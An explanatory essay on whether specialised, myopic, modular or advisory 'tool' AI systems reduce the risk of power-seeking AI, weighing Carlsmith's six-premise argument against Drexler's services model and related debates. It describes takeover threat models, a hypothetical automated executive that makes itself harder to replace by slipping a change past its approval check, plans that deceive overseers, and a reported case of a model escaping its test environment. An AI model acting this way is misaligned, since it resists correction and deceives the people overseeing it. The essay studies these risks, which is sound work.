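# Arguments that specialised, constrained or myopic AI systems reduce the risk of power-seeking AI

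## What argument are these considerations meant to answer?

In AI safety research, misaligned power-seeking means that an AI system gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend, because something is wrong with its objectives. Some researchers fear that future systems could permanently take control of the world from people this way. Others think the danger is smaller. Some expect developers to get most of what they want from specialised, short-sighted or deliberately limited systems that have little use for power. Some expect early failures to alert people while the systems are still weak enough to stop. Others point out that AI companies do not want to release a product that would ruin them along with everyone else.

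These considerations are all replies to the argument that power-seeking AI poses an existential risk. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote what is probably the most careful version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He divides the argument into six premises, which makes it fairly easy to see which ones each reply disputes.

### Why power helps with almost any goal

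An AI system built to prove mathematical theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs, even though its goal has nothing to do with money, as Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence*. The system also can't prove theorems while it is switched off, so it has a reason to prefer plans that keep it running. If its operators gave it a new goal, it would prove fewer theorems, so it has a reason to protect its current goal. A system built to run a factory or cure a disease would have nearly the same reasons to acquire money, keep running and protect its goal.

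Very different final goals can make the same intermediate goals useful, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. The intermediate goals usually listed are survival, keeping one's objectives intact, improving one's abilities, and gaining better technology and more resources. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as a set of options. The more options a planner has, the more likely one of them leads to an outcome it prefers.

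Some goals give a system little reason to seek power. Bales and colleagues note that money and influence do little for a system whose goal is to do nothing. Time also matters, because power takes a while to get and use. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith gives the example of a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power might help in principle, but the system may not have time to steal it.

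Some experimental evidence for the basic mechanism comes from a simple simulation, in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, and gave no direct reward for touching the objects. The players still learned to compete for them. Hiders blocked off their room, seekers used a ramp to get in, and hiders learned to lock the ramp away first. Carlsmith cites this as a rudimentary case of resource acquisition, but says it is unclear how much planning was involved and that the researchers seem to have set up the game to see whether tool use would emerge.

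Carlsmith singles out power-seeking among the ways AI can do harm because a power-seeking system would try to gain more power and resist correction. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. That could hurt people badly, but the system isn't trying to stop anyone from fixing it, so the harm is limited to what it can do with the control it already has. A system that hacked into extra computers to plan for storms better, or resisted removal from the grid, would be working against the people trying to correct it. That active opposition makes it a different kind of problem from nuclear contamination, which is also hard to clean up.

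### Which systems the argument is about

Carlsmith limits the argument to what he calls APS systems: advanced, planning and strategically aware.

A system has *advanced capabilities* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, hacking or persuasion. It doesn't have to be good at all of them, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith sets this threshold low on purpose, so some systems that meet it may not be very threatening.

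*Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, does this when it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead towards a win. A thermostat doesn't plan in this sense, and neither does a language model that writes a business plan on request, unless it is choosing its words to bring about some outcome.

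*Strategic awareness* is the property AlphaGo lacks. A strategically aware planner makes its plans using a model of the world broad enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. With that model, it could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to prevent its own shutdown. AlphaGo models only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars also lack strategic awareness, since they plan from a road map and short-range predictions of traffic.

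In 2021 he judged that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. By February 2025 he thought that AI agents already met many of the planning and motivation conditions for dangerous power-seeking, though he acknowledged that readers might disagree.

### The six premises

In plain words, Carlsmith's argument runs as follows. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
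2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways, in any situation they would meet in use, than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will meet situations in which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways. (Carlsmith has in mind more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.)
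5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise takes the earlier ones as given, and Carlsmith attaches a probability to each.

The third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence, and the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that they rely on it too much. Even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will seek power, and the claim that it will do so to the point of disempowering humanity is much stronger still. Thorstad says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Mathematicians and computer scientists have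 tried to close the gap between these claims with formal theorems, but Thorstad finds those too weak as well.

This seems logically right, and Carlsmith has moved some way towards it. In 2021 he answered that circumstances explain much of people's restraint. Few of us will devote our lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most of us would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. In the 2025 essay he concedes that his earlier account of instrumental convergence was too vague. An AI may have some reason to seek power and still not do so, depending on how likely the attempt is to succeed, how bad failure would be for its goals, what it would have to do along the way, and how good its best honest alternative is. He compares an employee who could try to hack the payment system for $10 million, with even odds of success, and then live on the run. Many employees would like the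 money but still wouldn't try.

Some of Thorstad's evidence is weaker than his logic. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it said it would not, giving sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can identify the right answer. Carlsmith had already granted in 2021 that capable systems would understand what people want, but he worried about whether they would pursue it.

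Thorstad's objection applies to any AI agent, however general and far-sighted. The replies covered here are more modest. On these views, an unrestricted system could be motivated to seek power, but developers may be able to avoid building one, avoid releasing it, or stop it in time.

### Where each reply bites

Specialised and advisory systems challenge the second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith agrees that many valuable tasks, such as translating languages or classifying proteins, don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, at least at 2021 levels of performance. If the rest of the useful work is like that, demand for dangerous agents could be low. The engineer Eric Drexler holds that advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind is both possible and desirable. A simpler version of this view, that advanced AI will just be a tool under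 human control, is the first objection listed in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025), a careers-advice organisation's introduction to the problem.

The second premise uses "incentive" in a wide sense, which makes it harder to refute. In Carlsmith's analogy, the cheapest way to make tables is out of flammable wood. Nobody wants a flammable table, but people want tables, so there is an incentive to make flammable ones. Similarly, companies might end up with strategically aware planners because the cheapest way to automate many tasks is to train one broad system, or because planning emerges as a by-product of training for something else.

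Myopia (giving weight only to near-term results) and capability limits are responses to the third premise, that safe APS systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones. Here the developer does build a planner that understands its situation, but looks for an easier safeguard than getting its objectives exactly right. A short-sighted planner gains little from power that would only be useful next year. A planner that is bad at hacking has fewer ways to grab power and more reason to settle for what people give it. Specialisation is also relevant here, because an APS system can itself be narrow. Carlsmith's example is a planner skilled at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy. It seems about as useful for curing cancer as a more general system, and much less dangerous.

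Developer caution bears on the fourth premise, which depends on someone deploying the dangerous systems. Carlsmith says that if house-cleaning robots kept killing people's cats, we should expect companies to have trouble selling the robots, rather than expect lots of dead cats. Bales and colleagues report a blunter version of this argument, that catastrophe would be bad for business.

The last considerations, warning shots and correction, are meant to answer the fifth premise, that power-seeking will grow until it disempowers people. A warning shot is misaligned power-seeking, or a clear precursor of it, in a system still weak enough to stop. Correction means noticing the behaviour and preventing the system from getting or keeping the power it seeks. Correction is easy if a laboratory notices that its system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, but hard if the system has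 already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

None of these replies has to refute a premise outright. The conclusion depends on every premise, so making any one of them less likely makes the conclusion less likely. But the fourth and fifth premises are about *some* systems. Even if 99% of the AI in use in 2040 is narrow and harmless, the remaining 1% could still include the systems the argument is about. To reduce the risk from those systems, the harmless ones would have to do something more, such as remove the demand for agents or help people guard against them. Carlsmith thinks both are possible.

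### Four properties that are easy to confuse

"Narrow", "modular", "short-sighted" and "limited" describe different properties, though people often talk as if a system with one of them had the others too. Household examples help to show the differences.

A chess program is *specialised* because it only plays chess. But it isn't myopic, since it will sacrifice a queen now for a checkmate several moves later.

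The voice assistant in a kitchen speaker is *modular*. One component detects the wake word, another turns speech into text, and others look up an answer and read it aloud. The assistant as a whole isn't specialised, because it takes questions on nearly any subject.

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word can be *myopic*, whatever the topic, if its training scores each guess only on the word that comes next and not on anything later in the conversation.

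A homework chatbot is *capability-limited* if its maker kept weapons chemistry out of its training material. It may still be good at history, French and algebra, and could tutor a child over a whole school year. A chatbot that knows the chemistry but refuses to discuss it is not capability-limited, because someone could still extract the knowledge. The chess program can't explain weapons chemistry either, but only because nobody needed it to.

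Modularity probably gives the least protection on its own. Carlsmith describes an automated chief executive made of separate parts. One part predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings. Another generates plans that should score well on that prediction. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would call a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the approved plan into tasks. No single part tries to maximise earnings, but together they form a strategically aware planner that does. The design does leave gaps between the parts where a person can check the work.

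Specialisation has its own hole. A system that is superb at breaking into computers and copying itself is as specialised as one could wish.

### What a reply has to show

A safer kind of system reduces the risk only if it passes four tests.

**Developers can build it.** This is harder than it sounds, because much of modern AI training selects for good performance without directly controlling which objectives the system learns. Carlsmith borrows the example of a system trained to get out of mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. Similarly, a developer who trains for short-sightedness could get a system that only looked short-sighted in training.

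Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness. He thinks that planning and strategic awareness help with a great deal of what people want from AI, and says he would take substantial comfort from learning otherwise. He is also wary of his own intuition, because people have often assumed that machines will need the same abilities humans use for a task, and he thinks their record is poor. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with little of the big-picture understanding that one might have expected driving to require. In 2025 he thought it likely that people could get a large amount of useful intellectual work from systems that aren't dangerous in this way.

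Safer systems reduce the risk only if people choose them over riskier ones. A modular system with a human checking each step may work well and still lose to a faster system without the human. When more companies and governments can build these systems, it is more likely that at least one will accept the risk, which puts pressure on the rest. A race to the bottom on safety isn't inevitable, though. Carlsmith notes that we don't see one among drug companies, which also compete to be first, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces keep safety standards from falling too far.

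Limits on an AI system may not keep it safe as capabilities grow. Ten minutes is little time for a human hacker, but a much faster machine might do a lot in it. Capping a system's ability has a related weakness, since the capped system falls further behind as the most advanced systems improve, and the temptation to lift the cap grows. A temporary safeguard could still be very valuable if people used the time, and the limited systems themselves, to find a better one. Carlsmith takes this hope seriously, but warns that those systems might not come up with an adequate plan either.

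The tests have to be adapted somewhat for developer caution and warning shots, which aren't kinds of system. Developers must be able to tell a dangerous system from a safe one before release, and must be willing to accept the losses from holding the dangerous one back. After a warning, people must recognise what they have seen and have some remedy available. The last test stays almost the same, because detection must still keep up with systems that get better at predicting what their overseers will notice.

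## Could many specialised services replace general agents?

If a large collection of narrow systems could do everything people want from a general one, there would be much less reason to build APS systems. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the most detailed case that it could. Drexler thought advanced AI could look more like the software industry, with a huge number of products that each do a job for somebody, which he calls comprehensive AI services. Many AI safety researchers at the time instead pictured a single agent that keeps rewriting itself until it far surpasses human intelligence.

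### What a service is

A service is a task done for a client, which may be a person or another program. It delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation, which ends when the system outputs the text in another language.

A service with a narrow task may still need broad knowledge. An excellent translation system, for example, might need to know a lot of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of them. Drexler sees no reason why this knowledge should lead to strategic behaviour if the training rewards only good, efficient translation. In Carlsmith's terms, such a system could know a great deal about power and still lack strategic awareness, because it doesn't use that knowledge to make plans.

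Drexler also separates learning from competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for already knowing how to do things. In people the two usually go together, but a developer can train an AI system, freeze it and ship it as fixed software. To improve it, the developer pools data from all the copies in use, trains a new version and tests it before release. For example, a self-driving car doesn't have to learn from its own crashes if its maker can train the next version on millions of miles of driving by the whole fleet.

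Drexler argues that pushing harder for performance can make a system safer. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers because engineers optimised it for speed. Similarly, if developers penalise a system for the computing power it uses, training will tend to remove whatever doesn't help with the task. Drexler therefore expects well-optimised components to have no spare capacity for planning world domination.

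Stronger optimisation reduces risk only if the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and training penalises resource use and side effects. If someone trains a system to make as much money as it can on the internet, more optimisation increases the risk. Drexler acknowledges this and says that bad actors could use strong optimisation for such purposes.

The point about frozen systems is weaker than it looks. Rohin Shah (2019), in a LessWrong summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects that the usual worry is about systems that learn or plan while in use. A system with fixed parameters can do this if it has some external memory. For example, a language model that keeps notes between sessions can behave differently on Friday because of what it wrote on Monday, without any retraining.

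### How services produce new services

Drexler proposes services that build other services. These would handle jobs nobody has written a program for, which a collection of narrow programs otherwise seems unable to do.

To make a new system, AI researchers usually pick a problem, define a range of possible designs, write down an objective, and search for a design that scores well. By 2019 software could do parts of this, such as searching for better neural network designs, though people still had to define the range of designs to search. Drexler expects the automated share to grow gradually. If AI can eventually automate every human task, and AI research is made up of human tasks, then AI can eventually automate AI research.

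Suppose a shipping company wants to predict which containers will arrive damaged. One AI service interprets the request and asks what the company counts as damage. Another predicts what people might object to, such as a design that involves spying on dock workers. Others propose designs, build and test them, and try to break them. After release, others monitor the product and collect complaints. The finished product predicts which containers will arrive damaged and contains none of the services that built it.

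On this view, general intelligence is the ability to develop new abilities, and a network of services can have it even if no single service does. "Comprehensive" is the counterpart of "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Better development tools also help to build better development tools, so progress can be self-reinforcing without any single system modifying itself.

Drexler concludes that developers have remarkably little incentive to build a self-transforming general agent. A developer who knows how to build one could more easily use the same technology to provide services that give customers everything they want.

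This is a good argument against needing that particular kind of agent. But Carlsmith points out that many of Drexler's arguments concern self-improving or unbounded agents, and Carlsmith's argument doesn't require either. A system can still be APS if its software is fixed, if it plans only when someone gives it a task, or if it consists of many smaller systems. Drexler also expects people to want AI that plans and acts in the world, and he counts task-focused agents among the services. So someone could accept nearly all of Drexler's report and still expect companies to build many APS systems.

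### Specialists and generalists

Specialisation is attractive even for AI systems that plan, as Carlsmith's cancer-research planner shows. It is good at one kind of science but bad at hacking or persuasion. Carlsmith adds that specialists are often better at their jobs. For example, the torch and camera in an iPhone are worse than the best separate torches and cameras. Human organisations also divide labour, and developers can probably tune an AI system to a task much more thoroughly than an employer can tune a person.

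Generalists also have advantages. People carry an iPhone so that they don't have to carry a torch, a camera and a microphone. Carlsmith gives other examples. A factory owner would rather not buy new robots each time the product changes. Someone with a single personal assistant doesn't have to check that an email assistant has told a travel assistant about a cancelled meeting. Employers pay well for chief executives and generals with broad skills, though Carlsmith warns against reading too much into human job descriptions. Farmers, for example, have broad skills, but automating agriculture hasn't required a robot farmer.

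Drexler has a fair answer to the first two of these. If services can build new services cheaply, the factory owner can order new software for the old robots. Coordination can be a service too, so a customer might use one interface without ever seeing the dozens of programs behind it.

Scarce training data is the harder problem. Developers can train a translator on an enormous amount of text, but there aren't millions of examples of people designing a good national railway or running a company well. Drawing on the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Carlsmith suggests that the best way to automate such tasks may be to train a system broadly, perhaps in multi-agent environments that reward planning, until it can learn new tasks from very little data. The system could specialise later, but it would already have general abilities and a broad understanding of how the world works.

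The computer engineer Wei Dai made a similar point in the discussion under Shah's summary. Shah had suggested a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. Dai asked how anyone would build it when there is so little data and past technologies are such a poor guide to new ones. A narrow system would probably miss what was new about a situation. A general-purpose reasoner might do better, but it could also replace many of the narrow services. Shah replied that he couldn't really explain how to build it. He takes Drexler's model as a broad extrapolation in which AI keeps handling more complex tasks, one domain at a time. That is a reasonable forecast, but it doesn't answer Dai's question for the tasks where general judgement matters most.

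Carlsmith's examples of dangerous specialised systems include a program that hacks computers and copies itself, a scientific system that can design a new virus, and a system that controls automated weapons.

### The automated chief executive

Carlsmith's automated chief executive has four parts: an earnings predictor, a plan generator, an approval predictor and a program that assigns sub-tasks. Each would look like an ordinary service on its own. A hypothetical battery company run by all four illustrates what they do together.

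The generator produces three plans. The company could cut its prices, buy the mine that supplies most of its rivals, or bribe an official to block a rival's new factory. The earnings predictor estimates that these would raise long-term earnings by 3%, 12% and 15%. According to the approval predictor, a panel of judges would reject the bribe, so buying the mine is the best remaining plan. The last program divides the purchase into jobs for other systems, which estimate the mine's value, arrange a loan and draft an offer.

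The company has now gained power over its competitors, though none of the components had that as a goal. The earnings predictor estimated earnings, and the generator produced plans that would score well. But together the components have all the pieces of agentic planning. The predictor models the world and supplies the objective, the generator searches for actions, and the sub-task program carries them out. If the predictor's model includes how control of a mine affects profits, the system as a whole also has strategic awareness.

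Drexler's bounds also limit how long each component works, but the chosen plan can still reach far into the future. Even if the earnings predictor needs only a second to evaluate a plan, it predicts earnings over many years, so the plans selected are long-term ones.

Suppose the directors are thinking of going back to a human chief executive, and the predictor forecasts that earnings would fall if they did. Plans that make the switch harder will then score better. One such plan moves the company's records into a format that only the automated system can use easily. A panel of judges would see this as a routine software upgrade, so the approval predictor lets it through. The system has made itself harder to replace, although none of its components has a preference about being replaced.

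The approval predictor is the main safeguard, but it forecasts what judges would say, and judges can miss problems. The generator searches for plans that score well on both earnings and approval, so it will tend to find plans whose problems are hard to see, as well as plans that are fine. Carlsmith makes the general point that people's ratings of an AI system's behaviour track what they want only while they understand what it is doing, and that strong optimisation for high ratings can break this connection.

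Carlsmith stresses that somebody deliberately designed the system in his example to plan, using modular parts. He thinks modules that interact in complicated ways could also behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

### Where a person could interrupt it

The most useful point for a person to check the battery company's work is probably just before the last program divides up the winning plan, when there is a single plan that can be read in full. Earlier, the generator may be producing thousands of candidates. Later, the plan has been split into jobs like "convert the 2031 invoices", and someone who sees only one of those jobs has little chance of spotting the plan behind it. Real judges could also replace the approval predictor for the few plans that reach the final round, though they would need time to investigate, not just a summary.

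Including a person in the process doesn't automatically help. Carlsmith notes that if someone's work on a sub-task doesn't meaningfully constrain what the whole system does, it may not matter whether a human or a machine does it. For example, a manager who approves every plan slows the system down without changing what it does.

Speed is the main reason to remove even a good reviewer. Suppose a company's machines take ten hours to prepare a plan and a reviewer takes one hour to check it. Removing the reviewer would save about 9% of the total time. If faster machines prepare the plan in ten minutes, removing her would save about 86%, even though she is as quick and careful as before. Carlsmith expects this sort of efficiency pressure to push towards increasingly complete automation.

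Drexler disagrees, at least about the decisions that matter most. He distinguishes tactical decisions, such as steering a vehicle in battle, from strategic ones, such as whether to fight. He accepts that commanders and companies may hand tactical decisions to machines, because reaction time can be decisive. In strategy the stakes are higher, quality matters more than speed, and people have time to evaluate advice. A system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options to a person. Senior decision-makers probably also want to keep their authority.

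This seems right about buying a mine, since few boards would skip an hour's review of a purchase that takes months to complete. It's less convincing for the records conversion, which nobody would recognise as strategic. Most of a company's decisions don't obviously deserve the board's attention, and a planner can accomplish a lot through them. Drexler's distinction may also shift over time, because quarterly planning starts to look slow if a rival can redesign its products every week.

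Drexler makes a similar distinction within AI development. Basic research, such as finding a better training algorithm, can run quickly with little supervision because its results don't directly affect the world. Products do affect the world, but he regards human guidance as part of developing them, since developers have to find out what customers want. That gives companies a commercial reason to keep consulting people about what a product should do, but less reason to keep checking how the product does it once customers are happy.

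Dai pointed out that a bounded planning service, asked for a way to cure cancer, could still produce a harmful plan, even one that involved deceiving people who might stop it. A person who read the plan could reject it, but someone in a hurry to build a powerful agent could remove that step and send the plans straight to other machines. Shah conceded that he had overlooked this. He still thought the problem would be easier to handle, because the dangerous sub-goals would be in a plan that people can inspect and not in the hidden workings of the service that wrote it, though he admitted that he couldn't really say why he was confident of this. His view is plausible, because it's easier to search a written plan for lies than to search a neural network for an intention to lie.

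### Does a group of services have to act as one agent?

A stronger version of the composition objection is that any sufficiently capable group of AI systems will behave like a single agent with a single goal. Drexler says people in AI safety had widely assumed this in informal discussion, and he thinks the case for it is extraordinarily weak.

Drexler's argument starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices satisfy certain consistency conditions, it must choose as though it were maximising the expected value of some numerical score, called utility. Drexler accepts this description of individual services. But the conditions are easy to meet. A program that does nothing satisfies them, and so does a program that acts only once, because it makes no second choice that could conflict with the first. The theorem doesn't require the score to depend on the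 distant future or on anything outside the task.

It also doesn't extend from individuals to groups. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and game theory has many cases in which rational individuals end up with an outcome they all like less than another they could have reached. A group like that is poorly described as a single agent efficiently pursuing one goal.

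Drexler suggests that a client could have one service propose plans and a rival service look for flaws in them. The client can also question each service separately, which isn't possible with the parts of a single mind. Collusion is hard if the services are fixed functions that can't negotiate or adapt to one another. Developers can limit what each service passes on by restricting the information it receives. They can also monitor which services a system consults. A program that organises food production has good reasons to consult a service about delivery routes, but consulting one about making nerve poisons should prompt an investigation.

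Drexler's argument shows that services don't have to merge into an agent, but it doesn't rule out Carlsmith's example, in which the designers connect the parts so that they work towards one objective. Drexler agrees that people could do this. He says that combinations of services could reproduce any complex agent behaviour, up to that of a single general agent, and that unintended agent-like behaviour is a real concern. He expects developers to learn which designs to avoid from many small failures of this kind. He also thinks it's easier to prevent trouble in a system of stable, separate components than to contain a self-modifying agent that may be working against its makers.

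That last comparison seems fair. The battery company would be easier to investigate than a single neural network doing the same job, because an investigator could read the rejected plans and their scores. But this advantage depends on the company keeping the parts separate and on someone checking the records it keeps. It also depends on the critics reporting the flaws they find, which is harder to assume if all the services come from the same model.

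### Foundation models

Drexler finished his report just before large language models became central to the field. Companies now build many products on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. GPT-3, a language model that Carlsmith discusses, is an early example. OpenAI trained it to predict all sorts of text, and could then fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples) for jobs like writing code.

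This order of events is a problem for the services model. Drexler had expected optimisation to remove irrelevant abilities, so that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route. A translation service built on a foundation model may be able to plan the route, write the code for the vehicle and explain how to steal it. It is then specialised mostly because of what people ask it to do. This is a much weaker safeguard than lacking the other abilities, because a bad instruction or a flaw in its training could bring them out.

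Limiting what each component knows also becomes harder. Carlsmith notes that training on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation. The text is likely to include discussions of AI companies, testing and shutdown. A company could train on less text, but it would lose some of the general competence that made the foundation model useful.

Shah had anticipated part of this in 2019. He thought deep learning had shown that end-to-end training, in which one network learns the whole job from input to output, tends to beat systems that people assemble from designed stages. This had happened in computer vision and language, and seemed to be happening in robotics. He therefore expected comprehensive services to come first, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. Once someone could build a single general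 agent, he expected it to outperform those services at most tasks. Drexler accepted in his report that end-to-end training is powerful, but argued that it works within the scope of a task. He thought the best way to build a broad capability, which involves many tasks, was to combine well-focused systems.

Language models provided evidence for Shah's view on this question. A single network could translate, summarise, write software and answer medical questions, and Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected specialised systems to provide these services. He also granted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that his argument about their extra complexity was now much weaker. He didn't find language models reassuring either, because a model with no goals of its own can play the part of an agent with very bad goals, depending on the prompt.

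But Drexler thought the services picture had survived in a different form. General ability makes specialisation easier, because a developer can start with a capable model and give it a narrow role through further training and instructions, which can also make it cheaper and more reliable. Developers can still diversify the models that check one another, and choose whether to give them memory or let them communicate. Drexler also noted that language models had learned an enormous amount from text without acting in the world, which supports his old claim that knowledge and goals can be separated. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a well-organised group of task-focused ones, though he thought people would probably build powerful single agents anyway.

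This answer supports dividing work into separate roles more than it supports the safety of the components. A company can still have one copy of a model make proposals and another criticise them, and that is worth doing. But Drexler's original components were safe partly because they could do little beyond their own tasks. If the proposer and the critic are copies of one general model, they may share the same blind spots, and each has most of the abilities that an APS system would need. Adoption data would show how often companies choose narrow roles over broad ones, but a system in a narrow role can still have broad abilities.

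### Would the services arrive first?

Even if people do build dangerous general agents, Drexler expects highly capable services to exist first, so people could use them to prepare. Security services could find and fix weaknesses in computer systems, and others could help researchers work out how to control an agent before anyone switches one on. The agent would then face defenders who already had tools of comparable ability. According to Shah, Drexler developed this part of the report partly in response to people, including Shah, who kept telling him that a single agent would outperform the services.

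Dai couldn't see why there would be time to prepare. If services can do almost anything, they can help someone build an agent, and a person who hoped to take over the world would have a strong reason to ask for that early. Shah's best answer was that existing techniques produced systems that optimise over limited time horizons, and that it was unclear how to build a very long-term planner with them. Agents might therefore need a breakthrough that services didn't. Dai asked why that breakthrough should come later than the ones that comprehensive services would need. Shah agreed that this was an important point of disagreement and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to settle it.

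Foundation models seem to shorten the head start. If a single general model can supply the translation service, the security service and the core of an agent, a company may be able to build all three at around the same time. Drexler wrote in 2019 that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, that services would make agents easier to build, and that someone would probably build them unless others actively prevented it. The defenders he describes may still have time to prepare, but probably only by persuading or forcing developers to wait.

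## Could AI systems that only predict or advise be enough?

Some of Drexler's services act in the world, for example by driving vehicles. Tool AI is a stricter idea, in which the system only gives people information or advice and they decide what to do with it. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to make superintelligent AI safe. He complained that the Institute seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent, in a section reposted online as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

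### A planner that doesn't drive

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by things like distance and likely traffic, then shows the driver the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or take another road. Google Maps plans routes better than people do, but it has no goal that depends on drivers following its advice, so deceiving them would serve no purpose.

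An agent calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but displays the result instead, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, and Karnofsky expected this to remain true of very advanced AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Institute, distrusted the comparison with Google Maps, which is far simpler than a human brain. Even the winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and he thought people would find it much harder to work out why it made any particular prediction. He also saw a problem with displaying the results to the user. A driver mostly wants to know how long the journey will take, but a plan to cure cancer has a vast number of consequences, and the program has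 to choose which ones to mention. To choose well, it needs a good model of what people care about, and building one is a large part of the problem that tool AI was supposed to avoid.

This reply is strongest for plans that are too complicated for anyone to check. It gives much less reason to worry about a program that predicts whether a molecule will bind to a protein, and a lot of useful advice is more like that prediction than like a complicated plan.

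A tool can also honestly advise its user to let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, describes a user who asks for the best plan using the available resources. The AI system is one of those resources, and possibly the most effective one, so the best plan may be to put it in charge.

Carlsmith adds that planning can help a system gather information and make predictions. Suppose an engineer asks a system whether a bridge will last another twenty years. The system might have to plan which maintenance records to trust, which simulations to run and when to stop looking, even if all it does is answer the question. Most of this planning is harmless, since it doesn't require a model of human politics. But a strategically aware planner with a long investigation ahead would have the usual reasons to want more computers.

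### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons, which concern what customers want and how systems learn.

Customers want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions, for example, would usually rather be driven there. A person who has to carry out the advice also adds delay and mistakes. Branwen's best example is "advanced chess", in which people compete with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and their choices still helped win games. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

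Chess shows this unusually clearly because every game ends with a score. A hospital may not learn for years whether a doctor was wrong to overrule a program, so it has weaker evidence about whether the doctor's involvement helps. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but he expects the pressure to remain.

His other argument would apply even if customers wanted only answers. A system that chooses its own data and computations can learn more from the same amount of each. For example, a researcher comparing several treatments can learn more by repeatedly shifting patients to the treatments whose effects are hardest to estimate than by giving each treatment the same number of patients. Branwen cites gains of 50% or more from such adaptive designs. Neural networks make similar choices through attention, which concentrates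 computation on the most relevant parts of an input. They can also learn to select training examples, tune their own settings or look things up in an external memory.

Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering. He adds the conditions that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough time horizon for exploration to be worthwhile.

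The proof doesn't show that the gap is large. It also uses a very broad idea of agency. Branwen counts choosing which words in a sentence to concentrate on as an action, but most of his examples could improve a system without making it an APS system. Language models also learned a great deal from text that they didn't choose. The argument about customers therefore seems like the bigger problem for tool AI, and developers have put a lot of work into agents.

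Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more worrying version of the learning argument in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They claim that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever the developers intended. One example is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If they are right, a developer who wants a very capable tool needs a different way to train it.

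### How Scientist AI is meant to work

The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They say a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have very few ways to act and no goals of its own.

The *world model* generates theories about what causes what. It doesn't settle on one theory. It gives each a weight according to Bayes' rule:

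P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The first term on the right is higher for theories that make the data likely. The second, called the prior, is higher for short theories and halves with each extra bit of description. A theory that needs ten more bits than another therefore starts out 1,024 times less likely.

The *inference machine* is a neural network that answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories fit everything known about a drug equally well. One predicts liver damage in 1% of patients, and the other predicts 31%. The right answer on this evidence is the average, 16%. A network trained in the ordinary way might settle on the first theory and confidently answer 1%. The aim is calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 16% chance happen about 16% of the time.

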